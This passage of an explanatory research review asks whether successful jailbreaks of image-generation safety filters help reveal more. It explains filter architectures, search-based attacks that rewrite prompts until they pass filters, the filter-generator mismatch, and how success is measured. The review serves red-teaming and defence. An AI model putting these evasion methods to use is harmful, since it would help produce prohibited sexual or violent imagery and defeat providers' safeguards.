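# Do Successful Jailbreaks of Image-Generation Safety Filters Reveal Further Vulnerabilities?

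## How image safety filters work and what the question means

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer these models to the public. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Providers prohibit some kinds of images, including sexual, violent and hateful ones. They enforce these rules largely with safety filters, which block requests or images that appear to break them.

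A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards and produces prohibited content. Researchers attack systems with such prompts to find weaknesses before others do, a practice called red-teaming. Those who get past a filter once often say that this helps them find other ways past it. If they are right, a provider who learns of one jailbreak should expect more, and blocking that one prompt will do little good. But the claim can be true in one sense and false in another, and it is hard to tell the two apart without knowing something about how the filters work.

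### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes three checks that apply when a user asks ChatGPT for a prohibited picture. First, classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, evaluate the request. If they find a violation, the service refuses before the image model receives anything. Otherwise, a monitor inside the image system examines the text and any uploaded pictures before generation begins. This monitor is itself an AI model, trained to reason about content policy. It also checks the finished image and can block it before it reaches the user.

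The image model is a safeguard too, since developers can train it to decline requests. Google's documentation for the Gemini image models separates three cases: the model replies in words that it can't make the image, a filter blocks the prompt, or a filter blocks the generated image. The reply carries a different code in each case.

An image generator begins from a random starting point, which is set by a number called the random seed. The same prompt therefore gives a different image each time, and some of those images may pass a filter that stops the others. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives an example in which a customer requests four images with one prompt and receives two, because the filter removed the rest. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can fix the random seed and reproduce an image exactly. OpenAI's customers apparently can't,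 since the company's API reference, *Create image*, lists no seed setting, though it allows up to ten images per request. Against a commercial service, a prompt therefore succeeds some fraction of the time, and one success or failure is weak evidence of what that fraction is.

For the 2.0 card, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to cause violations, and an automated grader marked 685 of the images as violating policy. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 that neither caught. These figures also allow a rough test of whether the two checks fail on the same cases. The prompt check missed about 23% of all the violating images and 31% of those the image check missed. In the product's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the corresponding figures are 52% and 54%. The checks' failures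 are therefore slightly correlated in the first mode and almost uncorrelated in thinking mode, so the second check catches many violations that the first misses.

### Three kinds of filter, and concept erasure

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), the first automated attack on image safety filters, divides them into text-based, image-based and text-image-based filters. Most research on image jailbreaks uses this classification.

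A text-based filter checks the prompt, and the simplest kind matches it against a list of words. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image safety, has about 20 terms for most of its categories, 202 for political figures and 440 for logos. It can't stop a description that uses none of its terms. The benchmark's other text filter is a classifier built on CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when a caption fits a picture. A classifier trained on those numbers can flag a risky prompt that contains no listed word.

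An image-based filter checks the generated image and ignores the prompt. Q16, one such filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, computes the image's CLIP embedding and compares it with two learned patterns, one for risky content and one for harmless content. It then labels the image according to the closer pattern.

Text-image-based filters use both text and image embeddings. The standard example came with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. According to Yang and colleagues, this filter compares the embedding of the generated image with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. The comparison doesn't use the user's prompt, despite the category's name.

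Concept erasure, unlike filtering, changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model no longer draws a given kind of content. The user still gets an image, but without the prohibited content. The difference matters because much of the evidence comes from erased models rather than filtered services. In *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chin, Fritz and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion. Three had retrained parts or small added modules that suppress a concept. The fourth left the weights unchanged and steered each image away from unsafe content during generation. All four return an image for every prompt, so a tester can measure how close each failed attempt came to producing the prohibited content. A service that returns an error message gives the tester much less information,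 and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs modification before it can handle one.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The definition of a jailbreak has two conditions, and it goes back to a formal one by Yang and colleagues. Write M for the text-to-image model and F for the filter, with F = 1 when the filter blocks and F = 0 when it does not. Take a target prompt that asks for prohibited content and that the filter blocks, so F = 1. Another prompt is "adversarial", in their terminology, if:

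1. the filter lets it through, so F = 0; and
2. the image that M makes from it has a similar visual meaning to what the target prompt asked for.

Without the second condition, almost any prompt that passes the filter would count as a jailbreak, even a request for a bowl of fruit. A prompt that a tester has altered until it passes may also have lost its original meaning, in which case the filter made no mistake by allowing it.

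OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows the size of the gap between the two conditions. OpenAI ran its larger 2.5 model on prompts meant to produce violations. In 77.0% of cases the result was a safe image, in 21.9% the safeguards blocked the request or the image, and in 1.09% a prohibited image would have reached the user. The same results give an attack success rate (the share of attempts counted as jailbreaks) of about 78% if every unblocked image counts, but about 1% under the two-part definition.

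Studies also define the second condition differently. Yang and colleagues ask whether the image resembles what a particular blocked request described. Others ask only whether it breaks a written rule, and Chin and colleagues require both. Here, semantic closeness means how closely the resulting image matches the original request.

Testers of commercial services usually have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and see results but can't see the weights, the filter's scores or its rules. In practice, some services reveal a little more. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a blocked request may return the stage of the block (input or output) and a broad category such as violence, but not the classifier's internal labels or scores. Google's Imagen guidelines describe an option that returns safety scores for the prompt and for the unblocked images, rounded to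 one decimal place, although Google withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. Unlike a bare refusal, a score lets a tester distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Two studies described as "black-box" may therefore differ a lot in how much feedback the testers had.

Each request to the system under test costs money and may draw attention, so researchers count these requests, known as target calls. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) sends every prompt three times and counts it as successful if at least one of the three images qualifies, so its budget of 2,500 target calls covers roughly 830 prompts. Allowing three tries also raises the success rate. If a prompt works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

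### Three meanings of "reveals more"

The claim that a jailbreak reveals further vulnerabilities could mean that the same prompt will work again on the same system, which is reuse. Yang and colleagues distinguish a one-time attack from one that resends a previously successful prompt. Reuse isn't automatic, because a new random seed gives a new image. It also lasts only as long as the system does. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2, the commercial service that Yang and colleagues attacked, in May 2026, along with DALL·E 3, so prompts found against those models can no longer be reused on OpenAI's service. When reuse succeeds, the tester learns that the same vulnerability remains and how reliably it can be exploited, but doesn't find another one.

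They could also mean that the jailbreak transfers, which is to say that it also works on another company's model, against a stricter filter, or for a different prohibited request. Transfer does add information, because it suggests that two systems share a fault, perhaps from similar training data or a common component. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, since the second system may lack the fault or may have it along with another layer that happens to catch this prompt.

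The last meaning is learning, in which the tester, human or machine, studies a successful prompt and gets better at finding different ones, even if the old prompt no longer works anywhere. Chin and colleagues automate this with experience replay, which stores past successes and shows some of them to a prompt-writing language model as examples for new attempts. Learning is the most interesting of the three meanings for a provider, because blocking the known prompts doesn't remove what the tester learned from them. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because a tester who finds ten more jailbreaks after the first might have found them anyway. The evidence therefore has to include a comparison with a search that had no access to the earlier success.

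These meanings can combine. A tester may learn something on an open model, where attempts are easy to make, and then apply it to a commercial service, as Chin and colleagues propose. This involves both learning and transfer, and either step can fail.

### Prompts, strategies and weaknesses

The word "vulnerabilities" is also ambiguous. A researcher can count successful prompts, strategies (general instructions for writing many different prompts), or the underlying weaknesses in the system that let the prompts through.

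These counts can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A service has one filter, which gives every finished image a violence score between 0 and 1. The provider's rule is to block images that score 0.5 or above, but an engineer has set the threshold to 0.8 by mistake. A tester using four strategies sends 1,000 prompts and gets 100 prohibited images, all with scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The tester has used four strategies and found 100 successful prompts but only one weakness, because correcting the threshold stops all 100 prompts from working.

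Suppose the tester had kept notes and found the last 50 jailbreaks much faster than the first 50. Earlier successes would have led to later ones, but the tester would still have discovered only one fault, the wrong threshold. Another tester with only three successful prompts might have found a different fault in each of three components, which would be far more useful to the provider.

The example makes it natural to define a weakness as whatever a single repair removes. This works well enough for a misplaced threshold, but less well when the repair is retraining a whole classifier, which may close a dozen unrelated gaps at once. Testers with black-box access also can't count weaknesses directly, because they see which prompts succeed but not why. They can only infer the number, which is the count that matters most to the provider, for instance from which prompts stop working at the same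 time after an update.

Published studies mostly count prompts, even when they use another term. Chin and colleagues write of identifying more vulnerabilities, but they measure the share of starting requests for which they obtained a jailbreak. Kharlapenko and colleagues search for strategies, but they too report the share of successful prompts. In the last stage of their procedure, they use 1,500 target calls, enough for 500 prompts, on the five best strategies, so the successful prompts from that stage come from at most five strategies. It is unknown how many weaknesses those five strategies exploit.

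### The two rival claims

Chin and colleagues argue that successful jailbreaks share patterns, and report that existing ones can "systematically facilitate the discovery of new vulnerabilities". They see this as good news for safety testing but also as a danger, since attackers could also use known jailbreaks to save effort. Their experiments used the open models with erasure or steering described above.

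Kharlapenko and colleagues report that earlier successes mostly fail to carry over on current commercial services. Providers often patch the human-written prompts that used to work. Automated attackers that start from such prompts tend to stay close to them, and attackers trained against a lenient filter fail against a strict one, even when both filters are used with the same image model. However, they also report that the strategies their own method discovers are often useful for new requests and can serve as the starting point for a search on a new system.

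Both reports could be accurate, since one group mainly tested learning on open models and the other mainly tested transfer to harder targets. They conflict on whether learning would also work on the harder targets. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried training attackers directly against a strict filter, but this failed because there were almost no successes to train on. A method that learns from past jailbreaks may never begin to improve if nearly every attempt fails.

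## Theoretical reasons for and against expecting one success to lead to another

A jailbreak proves that a filter made at least one mistake. Whether it helps a tester find another depends on how the filter's mistakes are distributed. They may be clustered, so that finding one leads to others nearby, or they may be isolated. The theoretical arguments on both sides are mostly about which is the case.

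### A boundary in a space of meanings

Yang and colleagues explain geometrically why their attack works. A prompt's embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where prompts with similar meanings lie near each other. A safety filter draws a boundary through this space and blocks every prompt on one side. Prompts that ask for the same prohibited image form a ball around the original request. If the boundary cuts through the ball, the prompts in the part on the allowed side are jailbreaks, because they keep the prohibited meaning but pass the filter.

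In this picture, a jailbreak nearly always has other jailbreaks close to it. The allowed slice of the ball has some thickness, so a tester inside it can usually take a small step in any direction and stay inside. Even when a prompt lies exactly on a smooth boundary, about half of its immediate surroundings are on the allowed side. A tester might need hundreds of attempts to find the slice, then only two or three more to find another prompt in it.

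Older research on classifiers gives some support for expecting one success to lead to another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied how much room is taken up by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. They looked for independent (orthogonal) alterations that each pushed a network for recognising handwritten digits towards a mistake. For a simple network they found 44 per image on average, and random mixtures of these fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, a type better suited to images, they found 15, and random mixtures worked 80% of the time. The mistakes of these small classifiers therefore formed large connected regions.

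Unlike a pixel, though, a prompt can't change by a tiny amount, because changing even one word moves it a noticeable distance. Many points in the space also correspond to no sentence that anyone could write, so a slice with plenty of volume might contain few prompts.

Yang and colleagues argue that even an image filter has a boundary in the space of prompts, but because the image varies with the random seed, that boundary is a gradual change from prompts that never pass to prompts that always do. This picture of a boundary is also only an intuition, and it doesn't establish how many slices there are. A smooth boundary leaves one large slice, while a very irregular one could leave thousands of tiny ones, and finding one of those would not help a tester find the next.

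### The gap between filter and generator

Another argument for expecting further successes applies even if the jailbreaks aren't neighbours. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) starts from the fact that a prompt filter uses text to judge safety, while an image generator uses the same text to guide a picture. The two typically split text into units differently and use different encoders, so the filter may miss a concept that the generator still draws.

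Li and colleagues call this the filter-generator discrepancy and define it as follows. Write A_F(x, c) for how recognisable a visual concept c in prompt x is to the filter, and A_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. An ideal change turns x into a new prompt x′ such that

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

A jailbreak may work by making a concept much harder for the filter to detect while leaving it about as clear to the generator. If so, each success exposes a difference between the two components, and the same difference should affect prompts on unrelated subjects. This is a reason to expect that learning from successful jailbreaks helps find others, and perhaps that jailbreaks transfer between services with similar components.

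Nobody can observe A_F or A_G directly, so Li and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. For the filter, they altered three sensitive words, making some versions unrecognisable to a text classifier's tokenizer, which splits text into known units. The unrecognisable versions changed the classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe in 63.3% of cases, and the others did so in 6.4%. For the generator, they relied on embedding similarity and the final images rather than testing it in isolation.

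Both parts of the definition matter because a prompt can get past the filter without producing prohibited content. With the filter ShieldGemma in front of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older attack got 59% of its prompts past the filter, but within four tries only 13% of requests produced an image that an automated judge marked unsafe. The attack by Li and colleagues got fewer prompts past the filter (49%), but more of its requests produced an image judged unsafe (32%).

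Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, examined both the filter and the generator. They tracked 20 prompts while an automated search rewrote them to pass ShieldLM, a filter built on a language model. The prompts moved from the unsafe region to the safe one in the filter's internal representation, but ended almost where they started in the text representation used by the generator, FLUX. This matches the expected discrepancy between filter and generator, though it partly results from the design of the search. Because the search rejected rewrites whose images strayed too far from the original request, it could hardly have ended elsewhere in the generator's space. The result does show that some prompts can pass the filter while staying close to the original request in the generator's representation.

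Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt, provided that a certain kind of cryptography is secure. Their proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. They concede that the model in the proof may be contrived. Anyone who knows the method can make such prompts at will, but someone who found one by chance would probably learn nothing from it that would help them find another, because small changes to a puzzle of this kind tend to ruin it.

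The mismatch argument also covers only part of a modern service. The six systems that Li and colleagues assembled filtered prompts but did not check images. An image filter should detect a hidden concept more easily the more faithfully the generator draws it. When a service also filters images, a mismatch between the prompt filter and the generator may therefore yield many prompts that pass the prompt filter but few jailbreaks.

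### Several filters at once

*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the boundary picture to services with several filters. The paper uses this analysis, which it calls the Detection Surface, to motivate a new attack, but the analysis also contains the main theoretical argument against expecting further successes to be easy.

It begins with definitions. Filter k rejects a prompt at point x if h_k(x) = 1 and accepts it if h_k(x) = 0. The points that it accepts form its safe region, B_k. A prompt has to pass every filter, so the safe region of a service with K filters is the intersection

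B = B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ B_K.

The Detection Surface is the union of all the filters' boundaries. The jailbreaks are the points of B whose images also stay close enough to the original request. Wen and colleagues call this set the evasion region. These definitions only restate in geometrical terms what a jailbreak is, so there is nothing to dispute yet.

Wen and colleagues assume that each filter's decision comes from a continuous score f_k(x), and that the filter rejects x when the score is zero or above. This is exact for classifiers that compute a score but, as they acknowledge, only approximate for word lists and for filters built on language models. They then claim three properties (conflict between filters, sparsity and non-convexity) and support each with some proof and some testing.

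Filters can conflict, meaning that a change that satisfies one trips another. If the filters give continuous scores, the quickest way to lower the score f_m is to move against its gradient, and a small step of size ε in that direction changes f_n by about −ε ∇f_m · ∇f_n. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so f_n rises. Whether the gradients of real filters oppose each other is an empirical question, which Wen and colleagues tested only indirectly, by running five rewriting strategies one at a time against five filters. One strategy succeeded 65% of the time against an image filter and 53% against a text-image filter, while another succeeded 71% of the time against a text filter and 56% against the same image filter. These results are consistent with conflict, but also with filters that differ only in strictness. Each strategy also succeeded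 more than half the time against both filters, which makes it a weak example of conflict.

**Sparsity.** Wen and colleagues prove that a random prompt's chance of landing in the evasion region can't exceed its chance of passing any one filter, so adding a filter never enlarges the region. They also suggest, without proof, that the chance tends towards the product of the separate pass rates, which would make it shrink exponentially as filters are added. This would hold if the filters' errors were independent, but if every filter had the same blind spot, adding more would not reduce the chance.

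*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an old reason to doubt that failures are independent. The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Dividing the rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts gives a ratio that is 1 when failures are independent and higher when they tend to coincide. For the two checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose failures are at most slightly correlated, this ratio is no higher than about 1.4, so multiplying their individual failure rates gives a fair approximation of the joint rate.

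To test sparsity, Wen and colleagues had a language model produce 10,000 random paraphrases of sexual prompts. With a text filter alone, 12.3% passed and kept enough of the original meaning. This share fell to 2.7% with an image filter added and to 0.4%, or 40 prompts, with a text-image filter as well. The decline is steep, but some decline was guaranteed because adding a filter can only block more prompts. Testing the product rule would also require each filter's pass rate on its own.

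A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A crescent, for example, isn't convex. The proof that the evasion region isn't convex assumes that the filter rejects some point on the line between two jailbreaks. To test this assumption, Wen and colleagues took 50 pairs of successful prompts from each of three datasets, moved in steps along the line between the two embeddings, and tried the nearest available prompt at each step. At the midpoint, 23.5% of these prompts worked for sexual content, and 19.2% and 15.6% worked for the other two datasets. If the nearest prompt is a fair substitute for the point itself, most of the straight paths left the region.

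Wen and colleagues treat the 23.5% as evidence of an obstacle. But on the same dataset, random paraphrases succeeded 0.4% of the time against three filters and 12.3% of the time against one. A tester who had two jailbreaks and tried something halfway between them would apparently do far better than one who paraphrased at random. The comparison is rough, because a directed search found the successful pairs, while the paraphrases were random. If the comparison holds up, one of the main pieces of evidence against expecting one success to lead to another also suggests that jailbreaks lie near each other.

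Much of the case against concerns the difficulty of finding the first success. Sparsity makes jailbreaks hard to find, but it doesn't show whether they cluster. The 40 surviving paraphrases could be variations on one idea or 40 unrelated flukes. If they cluster, then the rarer jailbreaks are overall, the more a known one helps in finding others. Non-convexity is a problem for long leaps between known successes, but much less so for small steps, since even a crescent-shaped region has an interior where a small enough step stays inside it. Only conflict between filters bears directly on a jailbreak's immediate neighbours. If conflict is common, the allowed slices are thin, and a small step away from one filter's boundary may cross another's.

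### One success rate, two kinds of system

In software testing, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a program's failure rate, the share of possible inputs that make it fail, from its failure pattern, where those inputs lie. The failing inputs may form compact blocks, narrow strips or isolated points. According to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), a failure region in the point pattern may contain just one test case. Earlier studies found blocks and strips more often than points, but the failure rate doesn't reveal which pattern a program has.

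The same is true of filters. Suppose that jailbreaks succeed on 5% of attempts against each of two services. In the scattered service, every attempt has a 5% chance of success, whatever happened before. In the clustered service, prompts fall into families of similar prompts. One family in ten is weak, and attempts from a weak family succeed half the time. Attempts from the other families never succeed. The overall rate is again 10% × 50% = 5%.

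Now a tester picks a family at random, tries one prompt from it and succeeds. Another prompt from that family still has a 5% chance of succeeding in the scattered service, but a 50% chance in the clustered service, because the first success proves that the family is weak.

The general formula uses θ for a family's chance of success and m for the average of θ over all families:

P(second success | first success) = E[θ²] / m = m + Var(θ) / m.

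In the clustered service, E[θ²] is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, so the chance is 0.025 / 0.05 = 0.5. In the scattered service, every family has the same θ, so the variance is zero and the chance stays at m. The success rate determines m but does not determine the variance.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a single attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of success after a success in the same family | 5% | 50% |
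| Chance of success after a failure in the same family | 5% | 2.6% |
| Chance of success in a new random family, after a success elsewhere | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts on one family | 40% | 10% |

In the clustered service, a success helps the tester only within the same family, and the chance of success returns to 5% when the tester moves to a new family chosen at random. A study that made ten attempts on each family and counted the families with at least one success would report 40% for the scattered service and 10% for the clustered one (last row). The clustered service would look much safer, even though a success there reveals far more.

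The best measurements of real systems in the literature considered here come from language models, and they group together all attempts at the same harmful request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each request's chance of success as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Before any attempts, the expected chance is α/(α + β). After one success on the first attempt, it is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from a simulation in the paper, it rises from 9% to 26%. Variation between requests can also reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

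*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found an even sharper split. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. This looks much more like the clustered service than the scattered one, but the evidence is about text and repeated attempts at the same request. It shows that some requests are easier than others, and a tester who happened to choose an easy one would do equally well without having seen an earlier success. Knowing which requests are easy is useful, but less so than learning how to get past the filter on new ones.

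A success rate alone therefore can't show whether one jailbreak leads to another. Records of individual attempts could be much more informative, because they show how often a success follows a success, how often it follows a failure, and how similar the two prompts were. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends publishing such records, after finding that changing only the evaluation procedure could move one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. It leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated attempts are genuine or are incoherent outputs that the judge wrongly accepted. A judge that consistently makes this mistake on one type of output will produce a cluster of apparent successes where the filter has no weakness.

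## How researchers check that the image is still the prohibited content

A search scored only on whether its prompts pass a filter tends to drift towards prompts that have lost their prohibited meaning, which inflates its success rate.

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues ran five published attacks on seven open image models, using the same 400 prohibited requests. A language model checked each prompt and a classifier checked each image. Two of the attacks, PGJ and DACA, use a language model to rewrite the request, and roughly 50% to 58% of their prompts passed both checks. After people reviewed the images, only 1% to 8% of the prompts still counted as successes. SneakyPrompt, by Yang and colleagues, had only 7% to 8% of its prompts pass both checks, but nearly all of those produced prohibited images. By the human count, it succeeded more often than PGJ on every model, although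 PGJ had passed the filters six or seven times as often.

The human count of harmful images is probably a little low. It never exceeds the count by the automated judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that people rechecked only the images GPT-4o had already marked as harmful. If so, they would not have caught any violations GPT-4o missed.

### Similarity as a constraint

A tester therefore wants the image that is closest to the original request among those that every filter accepts. Write t for the blocked request, p for a candidate prompt, M(p) for its image and s for some measure of similarity. The problem is then to

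maximise s(M(p), t), subject to F₁(p) = F₂(p) = … = F_K(p) = 0,

usually within a fixed number of target calls. Either half is trivial alone. The request itself would score about as well as anything on similarity, and the bowl of fruit satisfies every filter. Combining them is hard, especially when a filter examines the image, because an image closer to the request is also easier to recognise as prohibited. When Yang and colleagues raised their minimum similarity from 0.22 to 0.30, the search needed more target calls, and the prompts it found passed less often when sent again.

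Yang and colleagues turn each response, an image or a refusal, into a reward for a small neural network that chooses replacement words. On the q-th of at most Q target calls, the reward is

r = s(M(p), t) if the filter accepts, and r = −q/(10Q) if it blocks.

With a limit of 60 calls, the penalty for a refusal rises from about 0.002 on the first call to 0.1 on the last. The search stops when similarity reaches 0.26. If it never does, the search returns the prompt that passed the filter and came closest, so a returned prompt can still fall short of the threshold.

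Yang and colleagues define the bypass rate differently in two versions of their paper, which affects how to read their results. In the first version, the rate counts only prompts whose images preserve the prohibited content. In the later version, it counts every final prompt that passes the filter. Both versions report the same percentages.

Conversely, Chin and colleagues set a minimum similarity and search among the images that meet it for ones that a detector marks as prohibited.

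### Comparing the image with the words of the request

Yang and colleagues measure similarity with CLIP embeddings. The cosine similarity between a text embedding t and an image embedding v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|).

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions with no obvious meaning, but suppose there were only three, standing for violence, a kitchen and people. A request for a violent scene among people in a kitchen might have the embedding t = (1, 2, 2). A peaceful picture of people in the same kitchen might have v = (0, 2, 2). Then:

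- t · v = 1×0 + 2×2 + 2×2 = 8
- |t| = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3
- |v| = √(0 + 4 + 4) ≈ 2.83
- cos(t, v) ≈ 8 / (3 × 2.83) ≈ 0.94

A violent street scene with the embedding (2, 0, 1) would score 4 / (3 × 2.24) ≈ 0.60. The harmless picture scores much higher because cosine similarity gives no extra weight to the part of the request that made it prohibited.

Something similar seems to happen with real images. When Jin and colleagues tested PGJ on Stable Diffusion 1.5, GPT-4o judged that 37% of PGJ's images matched the original request. But only about 11% of the PGJ prompts that passed the filters produced a harmful image.

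CLIP gives low scores even to good matches between text and image, which is why the threshold of 0.26 looks very low beside the invented numbers. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues removed Stable Diffusion's filter and generated images from the original requests. Those images scored 0.298 on average against the requests. The jailbreaks averaged between 0.267 and 0.291, depending on the filter, and the researchers treat this closeness as evidence that the meaning survived.

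That evidence is weaker than it looks. The search was designed to continue until the score reached 0.26, so averages slightly above 0.26 are expected. There is also no score for a harmless version of the same scenes, so the peaceful kitchen might score 0.27 too. If it did, the measure would be useless for checking that the image is still the prohibited content.

### Comparing the image with other images

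A filtered service doesn't provide the image that the blocked request would have produced, so researchers can't use the more natural check of comparing the new image with that one. Chin and colleagues can make this comparison because their concept-erased and steered models return an image for every prompt, including the original request. They embed both images with ImageBind, a model that represents several kinds of data in one space, and require a cosine similarity of 0.7.

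However, their reference image is harmless, because they kept only requests for which the protected model's image broke no rule. A similarity of 1 would therefore mean that the jailbreak had failed. The comparison tests whether the jailbreak preserved the rest of the scene, and a separate detector has to confirm that the new image contains prohibited content.

To choose the threshold, the researchers asked 98 people to rate pairs of images from 1 (dissimilar) to 3 (highly similar). The table shows these ratings alongside the share of nudity requests that the researchers jailbroke on ESD, one of the concept-erased models.

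| Minimum similarity | Requests jailbroken on ESD | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 2.85 |
| 0.8 | 14.4% | 2.87 |
| 0.7 | 49.8% | 2.72 |
| 0.6 | 59.4% | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 67.4% | 1.56 |

Choosing 0.7 is reasonable, since the ratings fall sharply below it. But lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the success rate from 14% to 50% while barely changing the ratings. Two research teams could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack, even if people rated the images almost the same at both thresholds. Part of the steep drop in success rate at high thresholds may also come from using a harmless reference, because adding prohibited content to a picture makes it less like the original.

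The procedure Chin and colleagues describe has another gap. After a prompt passes the similarity check, they generate three images and count a success if the detector flags any of them. The flagged image may therefore not be the one that matched the request.

Yang and colleagues also compare whole sets of images, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network extracts numerical features from every image. If the two sets have average features μ₁ and μ₂, and matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describing how the features vary together, then

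FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower values mean more similar sets. For reference, sexual and violent images generated without a filter were at a distance of 113 from a collection of over 40,000 real sensitive images. Generated cats and dogs were at 299.

SneakyPrompt's images from DALL·E 2 had an FID of 187 when the search first found them and 243 when the prompts were sent again. The second figure is about 70% of the way from the sensitive reference to the cats and dogs, even though all the prompts passed the filter again. Much of the prohibited content might have disappeared. The figure might also reflect DALL·E 2's different visual style, since both references came from Stable Diffusion. FID can't show which explanation is right because it measures whole sets of images and can't identify which ones are prohibited.

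### What the matching requirement does to success rates

Chin and colleagues report results with and without the requirement that the image match the request. Each cell below gives the success rate for nudity, first without the requirement and then with it. P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk are earlier attacks that optimise the words or word fragments of a prompt.

| Protected model | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Chin and colleagues |
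|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 51.59% → 33.05% | 98.95% → 11.58% | 37.98% → 16.95% | 68.22% → 48.71% |
| SLD-MAX | 23.05% → 17.38% | 100% → 26.32% | 49.14% → 24.25% | 80.19% → 57.37% |
| Receler | 48.93% → 18.24% | 15.79% → 0% | 31.12% → 13.09% | 65.24% → 36.27% |
| AdvUnlearn | 11.80% → 3.22% | 14.74% → 2.11% | 10.52% → 4.08% | 42.81% → 17.60% |

On ESD, the requirement moves Ring-A-Bell from first place to last. The pattern is similar for violence, where Ring-A-Bell falls from 100% to 4.80% on ESD, while the method of Chin and colleagues falls from 84.41% to 61.73%.

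The detector had marked the images that Ring-A-Bell loses here as prohibited, but they don't resemble the picture that the original prompt produced. Such an image is a failure for a user who wants a particular prohibited picture, so the 11.58% is the relevant figure if the concern is that kind of user. The image still violates a provider's rule against nudity, so the 98.95% is the relevant figure if the concern is whether prohibited images appear at all.

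The comparison also favours the method of Chin and colleagues because its search took similarity into account. The three earlier attacks did not, and the similarity requirement removed their mismatched images afterwards. A version of Ring-A-Bell designed to stay close to the request might do much better than 11.58%. Ring-A-Bell was also tested on a different sample, 95 previously released prompts, while the other methods worked from 466 requests. On ESD, the requirement reduced Ring-A-Bell's successes from 94 prompts to 11.

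Even with this advantage, Chin and colleagues' method kept only about 71% of its successes on ESD and 41% on AdvUnlearn, the hardest model, where UnlearnDiffAtk kept 39%. On SLD-MAX, P4D kept a slightly larger share than their method did. The most reliable basis for comparison is the number of matching successes, which is highest for their method on all four models.

Some of the requests may also be harmless, and a close match to a harmless request is not evidence of a violation. The requests come from I2P, a public collection of prompts meant to produce inappropriate images. People who relabeled the collection for Jin and colleagues judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant. The share may differ in the part that Chin and colleagues used.

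### Detectors, vision-language judges and people

Regardless of similarity, researchers need a way to decide whether the image breaks the rule. Many studies use a specialised detector, such as NudeNet for nudity or Q16 for unsafe content in general. Others give the image and a written rule to a vision-language model. To check either method, researchers usually compare its results with human labels.

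Precision and recall describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged images that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, so a judge can have very high precision and still miss almost all real violations.

Jin and colleagues compared automated detectors on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 prohibited images, all labelled by people. Q16 detected 41% of the prohibited images, while GPT-4o detected 86% and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones.

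These images came from ordinary generation, though, and images that get past a strong filter may be harder to judge. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 such images from several commercial services and from different stages of their own search. Reviewers marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted. The team compared these labels with the results from earlier detectors and from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model given strict written criteria. The table gives precision and then recall for nudity on two services.

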